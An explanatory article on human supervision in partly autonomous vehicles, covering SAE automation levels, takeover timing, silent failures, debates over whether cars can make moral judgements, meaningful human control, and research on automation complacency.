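# Human intervention in partly autonomous vehicles: supervision, takeover and the limits of trust

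## What the human is asked to do at each level of automation

Partly autonomous vehicles are cars, lorries and taxis that drive themselves for part of a trip, or only in certain places, and depend on a person for the rest. That person's job differs a great deal from one kind of automation to the next. They may sit at the wheel and watch the road, sit at the wheel and read until an alarm sounds, or help from an office over a data link. People who want to keep a human involved usually argue that nobody can yet trust the software to drive safely everywhere. Some add that software cannot make moral judgements, meaning that it cannot weigh the interests and claims of the people a driving decision affects and give reasons for the result.

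The usual vocabulary for these jobs comes from an engineering standards body. Its current version is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), which engineers call J3016 after its document number. It has six levels. The September 2026 edition gives each one a short descriptor, with a warning that the descriptors are not the full definitions. In plain words they come to this:

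| Level | What the car does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving, though it may warn or brake in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest, and supervises |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and corrects the car |
| 3, conditional automation | Drives itself in set conditions | May look away, but must take over after an alert or an evident vehicle fault |
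| 4, high automation | Drives itself in set conditions and brings itself to safety | Nothing, while the system is on |
| 5, full automation | Drives itself wherever a human could | Nothing, while the system is on |

The levels of automation are based on the tasks that make up driving, which SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) lists as steering, speed control, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The list excludes choosing where to go. A feature's level depends on how many of these tasks it performs and on who or what must act as the fallback when the automation fails or reaches its limits.

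What the human is asked to do also depends on the operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that engineers designed the automation for. A domain can be as narrow as slow traffic on a motorway in fair weather with good lane markings. Level 3 and Level 4 systems have to prevent their own use outside their domain. At Level 2, the driver has to judge whether it is appropriate to switch the feature on.

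### One stopped car on a motorway

A car is travelling at 120 km/h in the centre lane at night with its automation on. The vehicle in front changes lanes abruptly, revealing a stationary car ahead. This is roughly what happened to a Ford Mustang Mach-E in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers this crash and one other.

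Under partial automation, the driver must already be watching the road, because the software may not brake for the stationary car. SAE International defines Level 2 on the understanding that the system cannot recognise or respond to some events, and the driver's duty is the same whether or not this is one of them. The driver has to see the obstacle, judge whether the car is slowing for it, and brake or steer if it is not. Waiting to see what the car will do uses up time needed for braking. The Ford in San Antonio was in partial automation, and NTSB investigators found no recorded braking or steering, by driver or system, before it struck the other car at 74.7 mph (120 km/h).

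Under conditional automation the emergency belongs to the car. The person in the driver's seat may be answering email. Responding to sudden hazards inside the operating domain is part of the system's normal work at Level 3, so the car itself has to detect the stationary vehicle and stop or go round it. The human comes in afterwards, if at all. Suppose the stopped car turns out to be part of a crash scene that blocks the way, and the system cannot negotiate it. The car then issues a takeover request, its signal that the driver must resume driving, and the driver steers past the wreckage by hand. (SAE's own term is "request to intervene", and some regulations have "transition demand".)

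Under high automation, the person is a passenger and may be asleep. The car handles obstacles itself and, if it cannot continue, brings itself to a safe stop. It may still sound an alert near the limit of its operating domain, for instance before the motorway ends, but safety does not depend on anyone responding.

The driver is responsible for split-second reactions at Level 2, and the car is from Level 3 upwards. Grabbing the wheel at the last moment, the popular picture of a "takeover", is by design the job of the Level 2 driver, who supervises the car with no promise of a warning. The Level 3 driver is supposed to get an alert and some time to respond.

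### The levels allocate tasks and do not rank safety

SAE International stated in 2021 that its levels of automation imply no order of merit, sophistication or deployment. Airport shuttles that run on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades because their surroundings are so simple. A Level 3 system that works on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to engineer. The manufacturer assigns a car's level based on what the feature's designers intended, and no test establishes it.

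The human's side of the table also describes what the design intends. In J3016, "role" means the role the design expects of a person, whatever that person is actually doing. SAE International's current edition gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on. That person still has the role of driver while neglecting it. In a more extreme example from the 2021 text, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep remains the designated fallback. A car's level is therefore not evidence that a human was paying attention, or could have been, though this is not a flaw in a classification scheme.

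Drivers may not understand the levels. One car can offer Level 2 on one stretch of road and Level 3 on the next, so the driver's duties may change mid-trip with little more than a new icon to signal it. Marketing has not helped. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* lists "L2.9 smart driving" among the slogans used at Chinese product launches, although J3016 does not allow fractional levels. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use J3016. They found a gap between the clarity it offers and what its audiences understand, but concluded that a clearly better taxonomy is hard to find.

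### Supervisor, fallback and remote helper

The supervisor must watch the road all the time. According to a Reuters report in TimesLIVE, almost every assisted-driving system on sale as of February 2026 needed a supervisor, including Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Ford's BlueCruise, the system in the San Antonio crash, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads, but they must still keep their eyes on the road.

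Many cars check whether the driver is paying attention, because the design depends on it. A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to judge whether the driver is attentive and issues alerts if not. According to City News Service, some older Chinese systems sensed small pulls on the steering wheel. Ford's system uses a camera pointed at the driver. Both methods measure attention indirectly, through a hand on the wheel or the direction of the driver's gaze. SAE International considers such monitoring most useful at Levels 2 and 3, to counter misuse and overreliance. Overreliance means depending on automation more than its abilities warrant, typically by ceasing to monitor it.

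At Level 3, the person acting as the fallback may look away but must resume driving on request. SAE calls the required state "receptive" and compares it to responding to a fire alarm, which a person can do without watching the alarm. The fallback must stay in the driver's seat, awake and fit to drive. The phrase "eyes off" tends to hide a further duty to act without a request. If a tyre bursts, the car may never issue one, and the person is expected to feel the vehicle pull to one side and act. Few Level 3 cars are on the road. TimesLIVE reported that Mercedes-Benz, the only carmaker to have offered Level 3 in the United States, had halted its programme there by February 2026, and that China had cleared its first Level 3 car two months earlier.

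The remote helper supports a car that has no driver in it, such as the robotaxis run by Waymo in the United States or Baidu's Apollo Go in China. In the 2021 edition, SAE International distinguished remote assistance from remote driving. A remote assistant gives information or advice when the car meets something it cannot manage, but the car still does all the driving. If a robotaxi stops for a large object in its lane, the assistant looks through the cameras, identifies an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time, which SAE does not count as automation. A car that needs a remote human to perform the fallback, even occasionally, is classified as Level 3, even if its front seats are empty.

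Remote assistance is now a job with its own training. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published voluntary guidance on how companies should train, qualify and reassess remote assistants, and on their interfaces and well-being at work (AVSC, 2026). It is less clear how much these assistants can do when many cars need help at once, and someone who helps one car at a time is poorly suited to that kind of failure. In March 2026 more than a hundred Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan after a "system error", according to ABC Color's *China regulará los vehículos autónomos para garantizar que operen con seguridad* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but passengers were stuck for a time and the cars disrupted traffic.

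### The planned handover

The exchange between a Level 3 car and its driver follows a fixed order, set out in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles.

1. The system detects that it is about to meet a situation outside its operating domain, or that one of its own parts has failed.
2. It issues a takeover request and keeps driving, perhaps slowing down.
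3. The driver puts the other task aside, looks up, works out what is going on, and makes a first deliberate input.
4. The driver brings the car under stable manual control, or, if no driver responds, the car may attempt a minimal risk manoeuvre: its own move to a safer state, such as slowing to a stop.

Whether a takeover works depends on the takeover time and the time budget. Takeover time runs from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there was no request, to the driver's first control action. The time budget runs from the request to when the car would crash or leave its operating domain. For an obstacle at distance *d* and a car at constant speed *v*, the budget is *d/v*. At 120 km/h a car covers about 33 metres a second, so a request issued 250 metres before a blocked lane gives the driver 7.5 seconds. If the car slows down, the driver has more time. Bryant Walker Smith,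 a law professor who studies automated driving, told Reuters in the TimesLIVE report that a Level 3 car must be able to carry on for at least six seconds after its warning and "probably much more". At 120 km/h, a car travels 200 metres in six seconds.

Researchers do not all stop the clock at the same point. Some stop it when the driver's hands return to the wheel, others at the first meaningful steering or braking. Liang and colleagues take the later point, commonly measured as a steering-wheel angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10%. Neither point marks the end of the job, since a driver who has begun to steer may still be some way from steering well. The review therefore treats takeover time as a minimum and proposes that the car should predict it and add a buffer:

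time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

Predicting how long a driver will need to take over is hard, because mean takeover times in published studies range from under one second to nearly twenty. Adding a very long buffer doesn't solve this, because drivers may mistake a request for a false alarm if it comes far too early.

If the driver does nothing, a Level 4 car must be able to reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A Level 3 car may manage this in some places, such as where there is an empty hard shoulder, but the definition does not guarantee it everywhere. As a last resort, some vehicles will stop in their own lane and switch on the hazard lights. SAE International's 2021 edition classifies this separately from the levels, as a "failure mitigation strategy". Stopping this way is better than driving on with nobody in charge,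 but it can leave a stationary car on a motorway.

### Silent failures and overrides

All of the above assumes that the system detects its own limit. In a silent failure, the automation makes an error without warning, and the driver must notice it unaided. In October 2025, a Changan car in assisted mode on an expressway in Jiangxi Province failed to detect a broken-down semi-trailer in its lane, and three members of one family died. City News Service reports that the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds and that the official investigation named overreliance and distraction as the primary causes.

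When a Level 2 system misses a stopped lorry, the lapse is not necessarily a "system failure" as J3016 defines the term. The 2021 definition excludes momentary lapses at Levels 1 and 2 that result from a feature's built-in design limits. If the designers never equipped the system to recognise a stopped lorry at the car's speed, it is working as specified, and the specification relies on the driver to notice the lorry and respond.

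A silent failure, in which the system makes an error without requesting a takeover, is in one way worse at Level 3. A driver who is supervising the system has some chance of spotting a lorry it has missed, but a Level 3 driver is allowed to look at a screen and gets no prompt to look up. The case for letting drivers look away therefore depends on how rare these errors are.

In an override, the driver intervenes without being asked, because of something they saw or felt, or because they want to drive. Level 2 and Level 3 systems must hand over control immediately. At higher levels, human intervention can itself be a hazard, so a Level 4 system may delay the handover, for example until the car is through a tight bend. SAE International notes that designers may bar users from performing the fallback altogether to reduce crash risk. Some driverless vehicles have no pedals or steering wheel, and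 a passenger's only means of intervening may be an emergency stop lever.

Discussions of partly autonomous cars often conflate three questions: whether a human is needed, whether a human can do what the design requires, and whether a human is fairly responsible for a crash. A Level 2 car on the motorway plainly needs a human, since its software will miss some stationary vehicles, but that person can do the job only if, after half an hour with nothing to do, they still see the obstacle or hear the alert and act within a few seconds. J3016 does not settle whether the driver is fairly responsible if the car hits the obstacle, because SAE describes its levels as technical rather than legal, and the standard assigns the driver a role whether or not anyone could have performed it.

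## The argument that a human must be able to intervene until cars can judge morally

Some people would keep a human in the car even if its software never missed a stationary lorry. Their reason is that some driving decisions are moral decisions, which they do not want software to make. Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Driving involves moral choices about who bears a risk, and how large a one.
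2. The car cannot judge morally.
3. The human in the driver's seat can, and can do so in time.
4. So a human must be able to intervene, at least until cars can judge morally.

The conclusion also depends on the usually unstated premise that the moral judgement has to be made on the road, at the moment of the choice. If someone could make it months earlier, steps 1 to 3 could all be true and the car could still drive without a human in the driver's seat.

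### Rare dilemmas and everyday risks

The standard example of a moral choice is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, described a similar choice for an automated car in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014). The car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. It can swerve off the bridge, which would cause a severe crash but involve no other vehicle. It can hit the bus head-on, which would cause a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which would avoid a crash if the bus driver corrects in time and cause a severe one if not. The bus has already drifted so far that a correction is unlikely.

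Few drivers will ever face a choice like the one involving the bus. *Incorporating ethics into artificial intelligence*, which argues that there is little need to teach machines ethics, calls it a grievous error to draw on such extreme cases. If these were the only moral choices in driving, the argument for a human on standby would apply to very few journeys.

In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), Goodall argues that anyone who transfers risk from one person to another is making an ethical choice, whether or not they notice. Drivers do this when they speed, or when they cross the centre line to give a cyclist more room. A car may also have to expose its own passengers to a small risk to spare other road users an equal or greater one. Goodall connects this problem with the legal idea of a duty to act in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (2014).

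Goodall's paper on crashes includes a simple formula for comparing the paths open to a car. For each path *X*, the software lists the possible outcomes *x*, multiplies the severity *s* of each by its probability if the car takes that path, and adds up the results:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

The software then takes the path with the lowest total. Estimating the probabilities is the main technical difficulty, while choosing values for *s* is the main moral one, because someone has to rate death, injury and a dented door on the same scale.

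Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road has a 3-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring the cyclist if it stays in its lane. Moving over the centre line cuts that to 1 in a million but adds a 1-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring an oncoming driver. If the injuries are equally severe, the total risk falls from 3 to 2 in a million, so under the formula, the car should move over. The oncoming driver might object to being put at risk, having had no part in the situation. The car could also wait behind the cyclist, which removes most of both risks but delays its passenger by half a minute. Somebody then has to decide how much delay is justified to reduce the risk of serious injury.

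Driving therefore involves many more moral choices than the trolley problem suggests. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because people can think through the common choices beforehand. Cars constantly overtake cyclists, for example, so people can decide on a minimum gap and write it into the software. Only the rare choices, like the bus on the bridge, seem to call for judgement on the spot.

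### Whether software can judge morally

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raised two objections to autonomous weapons that would matter for cars if they hold for machines in general. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a computational procedure, so a machine that only follows such procedures cannot exercise it. The second is that even a machine that always did what a good person would do would not do it for the right reasons. The three philosophers hoped that their objections would not count against unarmed machines.

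The objection about procedures has some merit when applied to driving. Goodall repeats an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin in which a fallen branch blocks a lane beside a double yellow line. A reasonable person would check for oncoming traffic and drive round it, but a car with strict instructions to obey the law would wait until someone cleared the branch. Programmers could add an exception, but they would have to define "obstruction" and "safe" in terms a computer can apply to sensor data that is always somewhat uncertain. Modern driving software learns much of its behaviour from examples, so engineers no longer have to write out every exception, although what it learns is still a procedure.

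The objection about reasons is harder to use as an argument for human intervention. A driver who swerves to avoid a child has probably not acted for a reason, in the sense of having weighed anything, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. If acting for the right reasons were the test, much emergency driving by humans would fail it too. Reasons matter more when people have time to think before choosing, and afterwards, when someone has to explain what happened.

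The fullest official treatment of the question came from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which drew up twenty ethical rules. The transport minister appointed the commission, and a former constitutional court judge chaired it. According to the Technical University of Munich's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates, and their ten months of work included trying out the cars.

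In rule 8, the commission holds that a real choice between one human life and another depends on the particular situation, so nobody can standardise it or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. Software therefore cannot replace "a responsible driver with the moral capacity to make correct judgements". The commission bases its argument on German law, under which a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may find that the driver was not culpable, given the circumstances. The court makes that judgement afterwards about a particular case, and programmers cannot turn it into a general rule in advance.

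Another worry is who gets to decide. The commission imagined a car on a hillside road that can avoid children playing ahead only by driving over the cliff. A human driver would choose whether to die to save them. In a highly automated car, the programmer has already made that choice, and even if it is ethically correct, someone else has decided whether the person in the car should die.

The commission still allowed a fair amount of programming. Rule 7 requires designers to prefer damage to property or animals over injury to people. The commission admitted that this could go wrong, for instance if the property is a road tanker that spills its oil or part of a city's power grid. It adopted the rule because engineers can implement it and it should prevent the most harm in most cases. Rule 9 forbids distinguishing between people by age, gender or physical or mental constitution, and forbids offsetting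 one victim against another. It also forbids people who create a traffic risk from sacrificing people who had no part in it. General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be acceptable if it lowers the risk to every road user equally. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand although it will harm a few people whom nobody can yet identify. Its members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can save only some of them.

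The commission accepted that the car cannot judge morally, but its rules on handover try to avoid relying on the driver in an emergency. Rule 17 requires designers of highly automated vehicles to make an abrupt, emergency handover to the driver virtually unnecessary. Rule 19 requires a vehicle in an emergency to reach a "safe condition" without human help. Where there is no time to hand over, the commission wanted the vehicle to keep control and carry out its minimal risk manoeuvre. It addressed dilemmas mostly through rule 5, which asks for cars to drive defensively enough, and in controllable enough places, to prevent dilemmas from arising.

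One option for the cases that still arise is a car that does not try to choose between victims. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) defends an approach close to the German guidance that the vehicle should simply try to stop if the human driver fails to act. Lawlor sets aside cars whose driver always keeps responsibility, as a pilot does with an autopilot on. Braking will sometimes kill more people than swerving would have. Its advantage is that the software does not have to compare lives and the passenger does not have to make a sudden decision.

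### Why nobody can hand over a two-second dilemma

Goodall's chapter on machine ethics lists nine objections to studying the ethics of automated cars. One is that a human will always be available to take control of Level 2 and Level 3 cars, so the human will make the ethical decisions. He was referring to an older American set of levels, but the driver's duties at those levels were much the same as in J3016.

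Goodall replies that the human may well be unavailable. For Level 2, he cites a test-track study in which a quarter of the participants read while the automation was on, with a researcher present. For Level 3, nobody had established how much warning drivers needed. As a rough guide, he used highway design standards, which recommend giving drivers 200 to 400 metres to perceive and react to an unusual situation at 100 km/h. That is 7 to 14 seconds, and radar at the time could detect objects about 9 seconds ahead. If an emergency leaves less time than the driver needs, the car keeps control and, by default, also makes the ethical decision.

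The highway figures are at the upper end of what drivers need, as Goodall's other paper acknowledges, and cover complex situations such as the approach to a toll plaza. Experiments have since measured takeover times directly. But even if drivers need far less time than the highway figures suggest, they still couldn't resolve a dilemma in time. If the car and the bus on the bridge are each travelling at 80 km/h, they close at about 44 metres a second, so a bus that crosses the line 90 metres away arrives in two seconds. In that time a Level 3 driver would have to hear the alarm, look up, see the bus, recognise the three options, weigh the lives involved and steer. A Level 2 driver who was already watching would skip the first two steps and might have time to brake, but hardly enough to deliberate.

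A longer warning would not solve the problem, because extra time tends to remove the dilemma. Robotics researchers call a situation in which every path open to a vehicle ends in a collision an "inevitable collision state". A car that is not yet in one can still avoid the crash, usually by braking. By Goodall's figures, a passenger car takes about three seconds to stop from 100 km/h, so a car that requested a takeover seven seconds ahead of an obstacle would have more than twice the time it needed to stop by itself. There are exceptions, such as a brake failure on a long descent, but in most cases a car that has time to hand over control should have avoided the dilemma.

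The software would also have to detect a dilemma in advance. Goodall describes a manoeuvre called the flying pass, in which a driver speeds towards a stationary queue and moves into an empty turning lane at the last moment. In sensor data it looks just like the start of a rear-end crash, so researchers studying near-crashes had to check video of the driver's face for signs of alarm. A car that alerted its driver whenever somebody nearby drove like this would raise many false alarms, and the driver would learn to ignore them.

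The claim that a human can judge in time therefore fails in the cases that seemed to need a human most, however good the human's moral judgement is. Goodall also doubts that this judgement is at its best during a crash, when drivers act under great stress, with little forethought and a narrow field of view.

### What a human can still decide

People can contribute much more when they have minutes or months to decide. The most far-reaching decisions come before the car is on the road, when engineers, managers and regulators settle how much room it gives a cyclist, how fast it passes a school and in what weather it won't drive. Goodall sees a disadvantage in this, because a human driver can decide how to crash as it happens, whereas an automated car follows logic that someone coded months or years earlier. For everyday risks, though, deciding early is an improvement. A committee that has crash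 statistics and includes a cyclists' representative is better placed to set a passing distance than a driver in a hurry. *Incorporating ethics into artificial intelligence* similarly argues that cars have no moral agency and that the kind of ethical choices people have always made can meet much of the challenge.

Before setting off, the driver or passenger can also refuse to use the automation on an unfamiliar mountain road, or put off the trip because of ice. These are moral choices because they affect other people on the road.

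During a trip, a human can correct situations that develop slowly. With the fallen branch, the car is stationary and nothing gets worse while someone thinks, so the driver or a remote assistant can judge that crossing the double line is reasonable and tell the car to go round. A driver can also switch to manual on seeing a group of children cycling a few hundred metres ahead, well before any of them is in danger. After a crash, people can investigate and change the software for every car that runs it. The German commission wanted an independent public agency to do this, and gave the impossibility of programming dilemmas as perhaps the strongest reason for having one.

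These decisions need someone with authority over the car and time to use it, but few need someone who can take the wheel within a second.

### Meaningful human control over a supervised car

If a human in the seat does not guarantee that anybody is morally in control, another test is needed. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). "Meaningful human control" was already a slogan in the debate over autonomous weapons, and they set two conditions for it.

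The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for it.

A Level 2 car comes up behind a wobbling cyclist on a country road. Its software keeps to the middle of the lane, which will leave the cyclist 60 centimetres of space. The driver would never knowingly pass so close. If the driver is watching and steers wide, the car and driver together respond to the cyclist's need for space, and tracking is satisfied. If the driver is reading a message, nothing in the car responds to that need, and tracking fails even though a human at the wheel has full power to intervene.

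Suppose the car clips the cyclist. If the driver knew that the feature ignores cyclists and left it on, the outcome traces back to the driver. If the driver believed, from the advertising, that the car leaves plenty of room, then the driver did not understand the system, and one looks instead to the company, perhaps to a manager who knew that the feature ignores cyclists and approved its release. If nobody in the company had thought about cyclists, the outcome may not trace back to anyone who understood what the car would do.

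By this standard, a car with nobody at the controls can be under meaningful human control if its engineers programmed a generous gap, the gap works, and they know they are responsible for it. A supervised car can fail both conditions. In *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, Banks, Shaw and Large review the ethics of what designers expect of drivers, and repeat a warning that drivers could be held fully accountable without having any control. They propose keeping the driver "in the loop" at all times. That would help with tracking if people could stay in the loop for hours while the car drives, but Banks and colleagues doubt that they can. The two conditions also leave open how well a driver must understand a feature before its behaviour counts as the driver's own.

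### When the human is the greater risk

The philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue that human intervention, treated so far as a safeguard, will become a hazard. They hold that it is unethical to sell driverless cars as long as they are more dangerous than human drivers, but that human driving should be illegal once driverless cars pose less risk to third parties. Anyone who took the wheel then would needlessly raise the risk to everyone nearby, as a drunk driver does now.

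They are skeptical of supervised automation at every stage. They expect that a person who supervises a car that is 99.9% reliable will soon stop paying attention and will lose driving skill through lack of practice. They also expect parents to send children to school alone in the car, in which case there may be nobody on board who can take over. A remote operator would be no better in an emergency, having had even less chance than a passenger to see the danger develop. The car could check whether its supervisor is alert and slow down if not, but they think buyers would lose interest in a self-driving car that needs watching.

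Sparrow and Howard's main argument is that people have a much weaker right to endanger others than themselves. They point to strong public support for drink-driving laws. They expect the courts to act first, when someone injured by a human driver sues on the grounds that the driver should have left the automation on. An obvious objection is that the public has never demanded speed limiters, which would also save many lives. Sparrow and Howard reply that speed limiters take something away from drivers, whereas automation looks like an improvement to the car. This is a prediction about public opinion, and people who enjoy driving may not see automation as an improvement.

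The German commission disagreed with Sparrow and Howard about compulsion. It accepted that more highly automated systems might be ethically required if they prevent enough harm, but held that greater safety alone could not justify making them mandatory, because people are entitled to make some unreasonable choices about their own lives. "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom", it wrote. Sparrow and Howard are more convincing where the risk falls on a pedestrian, who gains nothing from the driver's freedom. The commission's point is stronger against a general duty to own such a car or to let it drive on every journey.

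Their conclusion is about routine driving by humans in a world where fully autonomous cars have proved safer. It does not imply that a Level 2 driver should trust the car today, or that people should never intervene once such cars exist. A car that is safer than people on average can still be heading for a washed-out bridge that a passenger can see, and a passenger who then presses the stop button is acting on better information than the car's average safety record. Their argument does undermine the idea that the power to intervene carries no risk, since a person can use it wrongly.

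If humans can be the greater risk, perhaps the car should sometimes take control from them. Ajit Narayanan, a computer scientist in Auckland, proposed a scheme for this in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to take over...?* (2019). Its inputs are speed, position in the lane, and distance to the vehicle in front, and it uses fuzzy logic, which lets a statement such as "the speed is high-risk" be partly true. In his example, that statement is false up to 40 mph, wholly true from 80 mph, and partly true in between. One module assesses whether taking control is right, as a matter of duty, and another whether it is good, given the effect on the driver's autonomy. A third combines their outputs into a score. A high score means the car should take over, a low score means it should not, and a middling score is a grey area.

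Narayanan simulated the scheme with made-up sensor signals. It classed 61 of the 308 samples as cases for taking control, 227 as cases against and 20 as grey area, though these proportions mostly reflect the signals he fed in. A learning algorithm then derived explicit rules from the samples. The rule for taking over applied when the car was travelling above 66 mph, close to the vehicle ahead and near the edge of its lane.

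The scheme has two gaps that matter for handovers. First, its principle for taking control applies only when distance, lane position and speed are all high-risk at once. If a driver is asleep but perfectly centred in the lane, heading for a stopped car at 75 mph, neither of the two basic principles would apply on the published settings, and the score would fall in the grey area. Second, the car may return control once the readings are low-risk again, but none of the inputs measures whether the driver is awake or has looked up. A scheme for deciding when to respect a driver's autonomy should check that the driver is able to exercise it. Narayanan chose the settings for demonstration and leaves the real ones to designers, so both gaps could be fixed.

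Narayanan also built a version for dilemmas, with the age of the pedestrian ahead as one input. From 26 simulated samples, the algorithm derived two rules, one favouring swerving when the pedestrian is under 20 and the other favouring braking and going straight on when the pedestrian is over 30. He calls the underlying principles uncontroversial, but Rule 9 of the German commission had prohibited this use of age two years earlier.

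### Three meanings of "trusted"

The claim that nobody can trust the car yet may mean that the car is not safer than a human on average, that it spreads risk in a way people should not accept, or that nobody can answer for its reasons. A human on standby would do something different about each problem.

**Safer on average.** This is a matter of counting. Goodall's paper on crashes repeats a calculation by Bryant Walker Smith. If human drivers crash once every *r* miles on average, the chance that an equally safe car covers *m* miles without a crash is e^(−m/r). To be 99% confident that the automated car is safer, that chance has to fall to 0.01, which gives

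m = r · ln 100 ≈ 4.6 r

In the United States in 2009, vehicles travelled an average of about 158,000 miles per crash and 65 million miles per fatal crash. To show a lower crash rate, an automated car would need to drive about 725,000 miles without any crash, or 300 million without a fatal one, and more if it had a crash along the way. It would have to drive those miles in representative conditions and without human help. Google's test cars had covered 435,000 miles by April 2013, but their test drivers intervened to prevent hazards, so the record reflects the car and the human together and cannot show that either would be safe alone.

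Automated cars could reduce total harm but still spread risk in an unacceptable way. Goodall uses Lin's example of a fleet that reduces deaths overall but kills more cyclists. Software that minimises total harm would also tend to steer towards a car with a better safety rating or a motorcyclist wearing a helmet, because the people it hit would be more likely to survive. This would penalise people for taking precautions.

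Researchers in ethical motion planning build such considerations into the software that chooses a car's path. In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023) scored possible paths on total risk, how equally the risk is shared, and how badly off the worst-placed person is. In *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025), Li and Okhrin trained a simulated car with a penalty that combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm, and reported less risk to other road users than with their comparison methods. This result concerns how risk is divided between the car's occupants and everyone else. Both studies were simulations, and people chose the weights in both. Researchers can show that a car follows a given distribution of risk, but the people who share the road with it should judge whether that distribution is fair.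 A standby driver can do little about the distribution, because it results from millions of small choices that no individual driver would notice.

In *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* (2016), Goodall imagines a driverless car killing a drunk man who trips off the pavement into its path at night. If a human had been driving, everyone would have called the death an accident, because no reasonable person could have swerved in time. With a driverless car, people would judge the code and its programmers instead. The programmers had time to think beforehand, so people can reasonably ask them to explain their decisions.

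Narayanan claims that his scheme can supply reasons, and in a sense it does, since anyone can read the rules it derives. But a transparent rule can still be forbidden, as the rule about pedestrians under 20 is under the German commission's rules.

Newer driving models produce reasons in ordinary language. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that writes a short causal explanation with each planned path, for example that it is slowing down because of a pedestrian at a crossing. In simulation, it had fewer close encounters with other road users than a version that only planned paths. This is evidence about average safety, but weaker evidence of answerability. The developers had to train the model specifically to make its explanations match its driving, so a match can't be assumed, and the explanations are about traffic rather than about whose interests should give way. An investigator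 could still use them after a crash to find out what the software had detected. If it had detected the cyclist and still left 60 centimetres, someone at the company would have to explain why.

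## Why people monitor reliable automation badly

The driver of a Level 2 car has to watch a system that is nearly always right and step in when it is wrong. People did this job in chemical plants and airliners decades before they did it in cars, and much of the theory about why they do it badly comes from those settings. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how automating an industrial process can add to its operator's problems. Designers automate because they think people are unreliable, yet they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, along with the job of checking a machine installed because it does the work better than a person.

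Automation is hard to check when a computer decides faster than a person and uses more information. Nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Similarly, a driver can see that the car is holding its lane, but often cannot tell whether the software has detected a stationary lorry ahead until the car brakes or fails to brake.

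Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, based her argument on earlier studies of plant operators and pilots and ran no experiment for the paper. She did not discuss cars, but she described early versions of most of the explanations that researchers now apply to drivers.

### Attention fades when little happens

Bainbridge concluded from N. H. Mackworth's vigilance studies, published in 1950, that after about half an hour even a highly motivated person can no longer keep their attention on a display that hardly ever changes, though they may still be looking at it. She called monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible" and wanted automatic alarms to do it. But somebody then has to notice when the alarm is not working, and an operator who could not keep watching the process will not keep watching the alarm either. A Level 2 driver has the same problem when the automation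 fails without warning.

The half-hour figure may not apply to driving. A motorway gives the driver plenty to look at, including traffic, weather and scenery, but the car rarely makes a mistake.

### Trust grows with each uneventful trip

People also stop checking systems that seem to work without them. Researchers call this complacency, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, presented their results as the first empirical evidence of its effect on performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant, either high or low, in one condition and switched between low and high every ten minutes in the other. After about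 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at catching the missed malfunctions if the detection rate had stayed constant.

When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. This is some evidence against the vigilance explanation, since attention should have faded there too, although the sessions may have been too short to show it. The result suggests that people ration their attention, and that other tasks, which a driver with a phone always has, draw it away from whatever has been behaving predictably.

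The experiment is limited as evidence about cars. It compared constant with changing reliability, so it tells us more about the effect of consistency than about the effect of very high reliability. It also had to include enough failures to measure within half an hour, whereas a driver may go months without seeing one. Banks and colleagues cite Donald Norman, who studies design, for the broader claim that automation is most dangerous when it behaves consistently and reliably most of the time.

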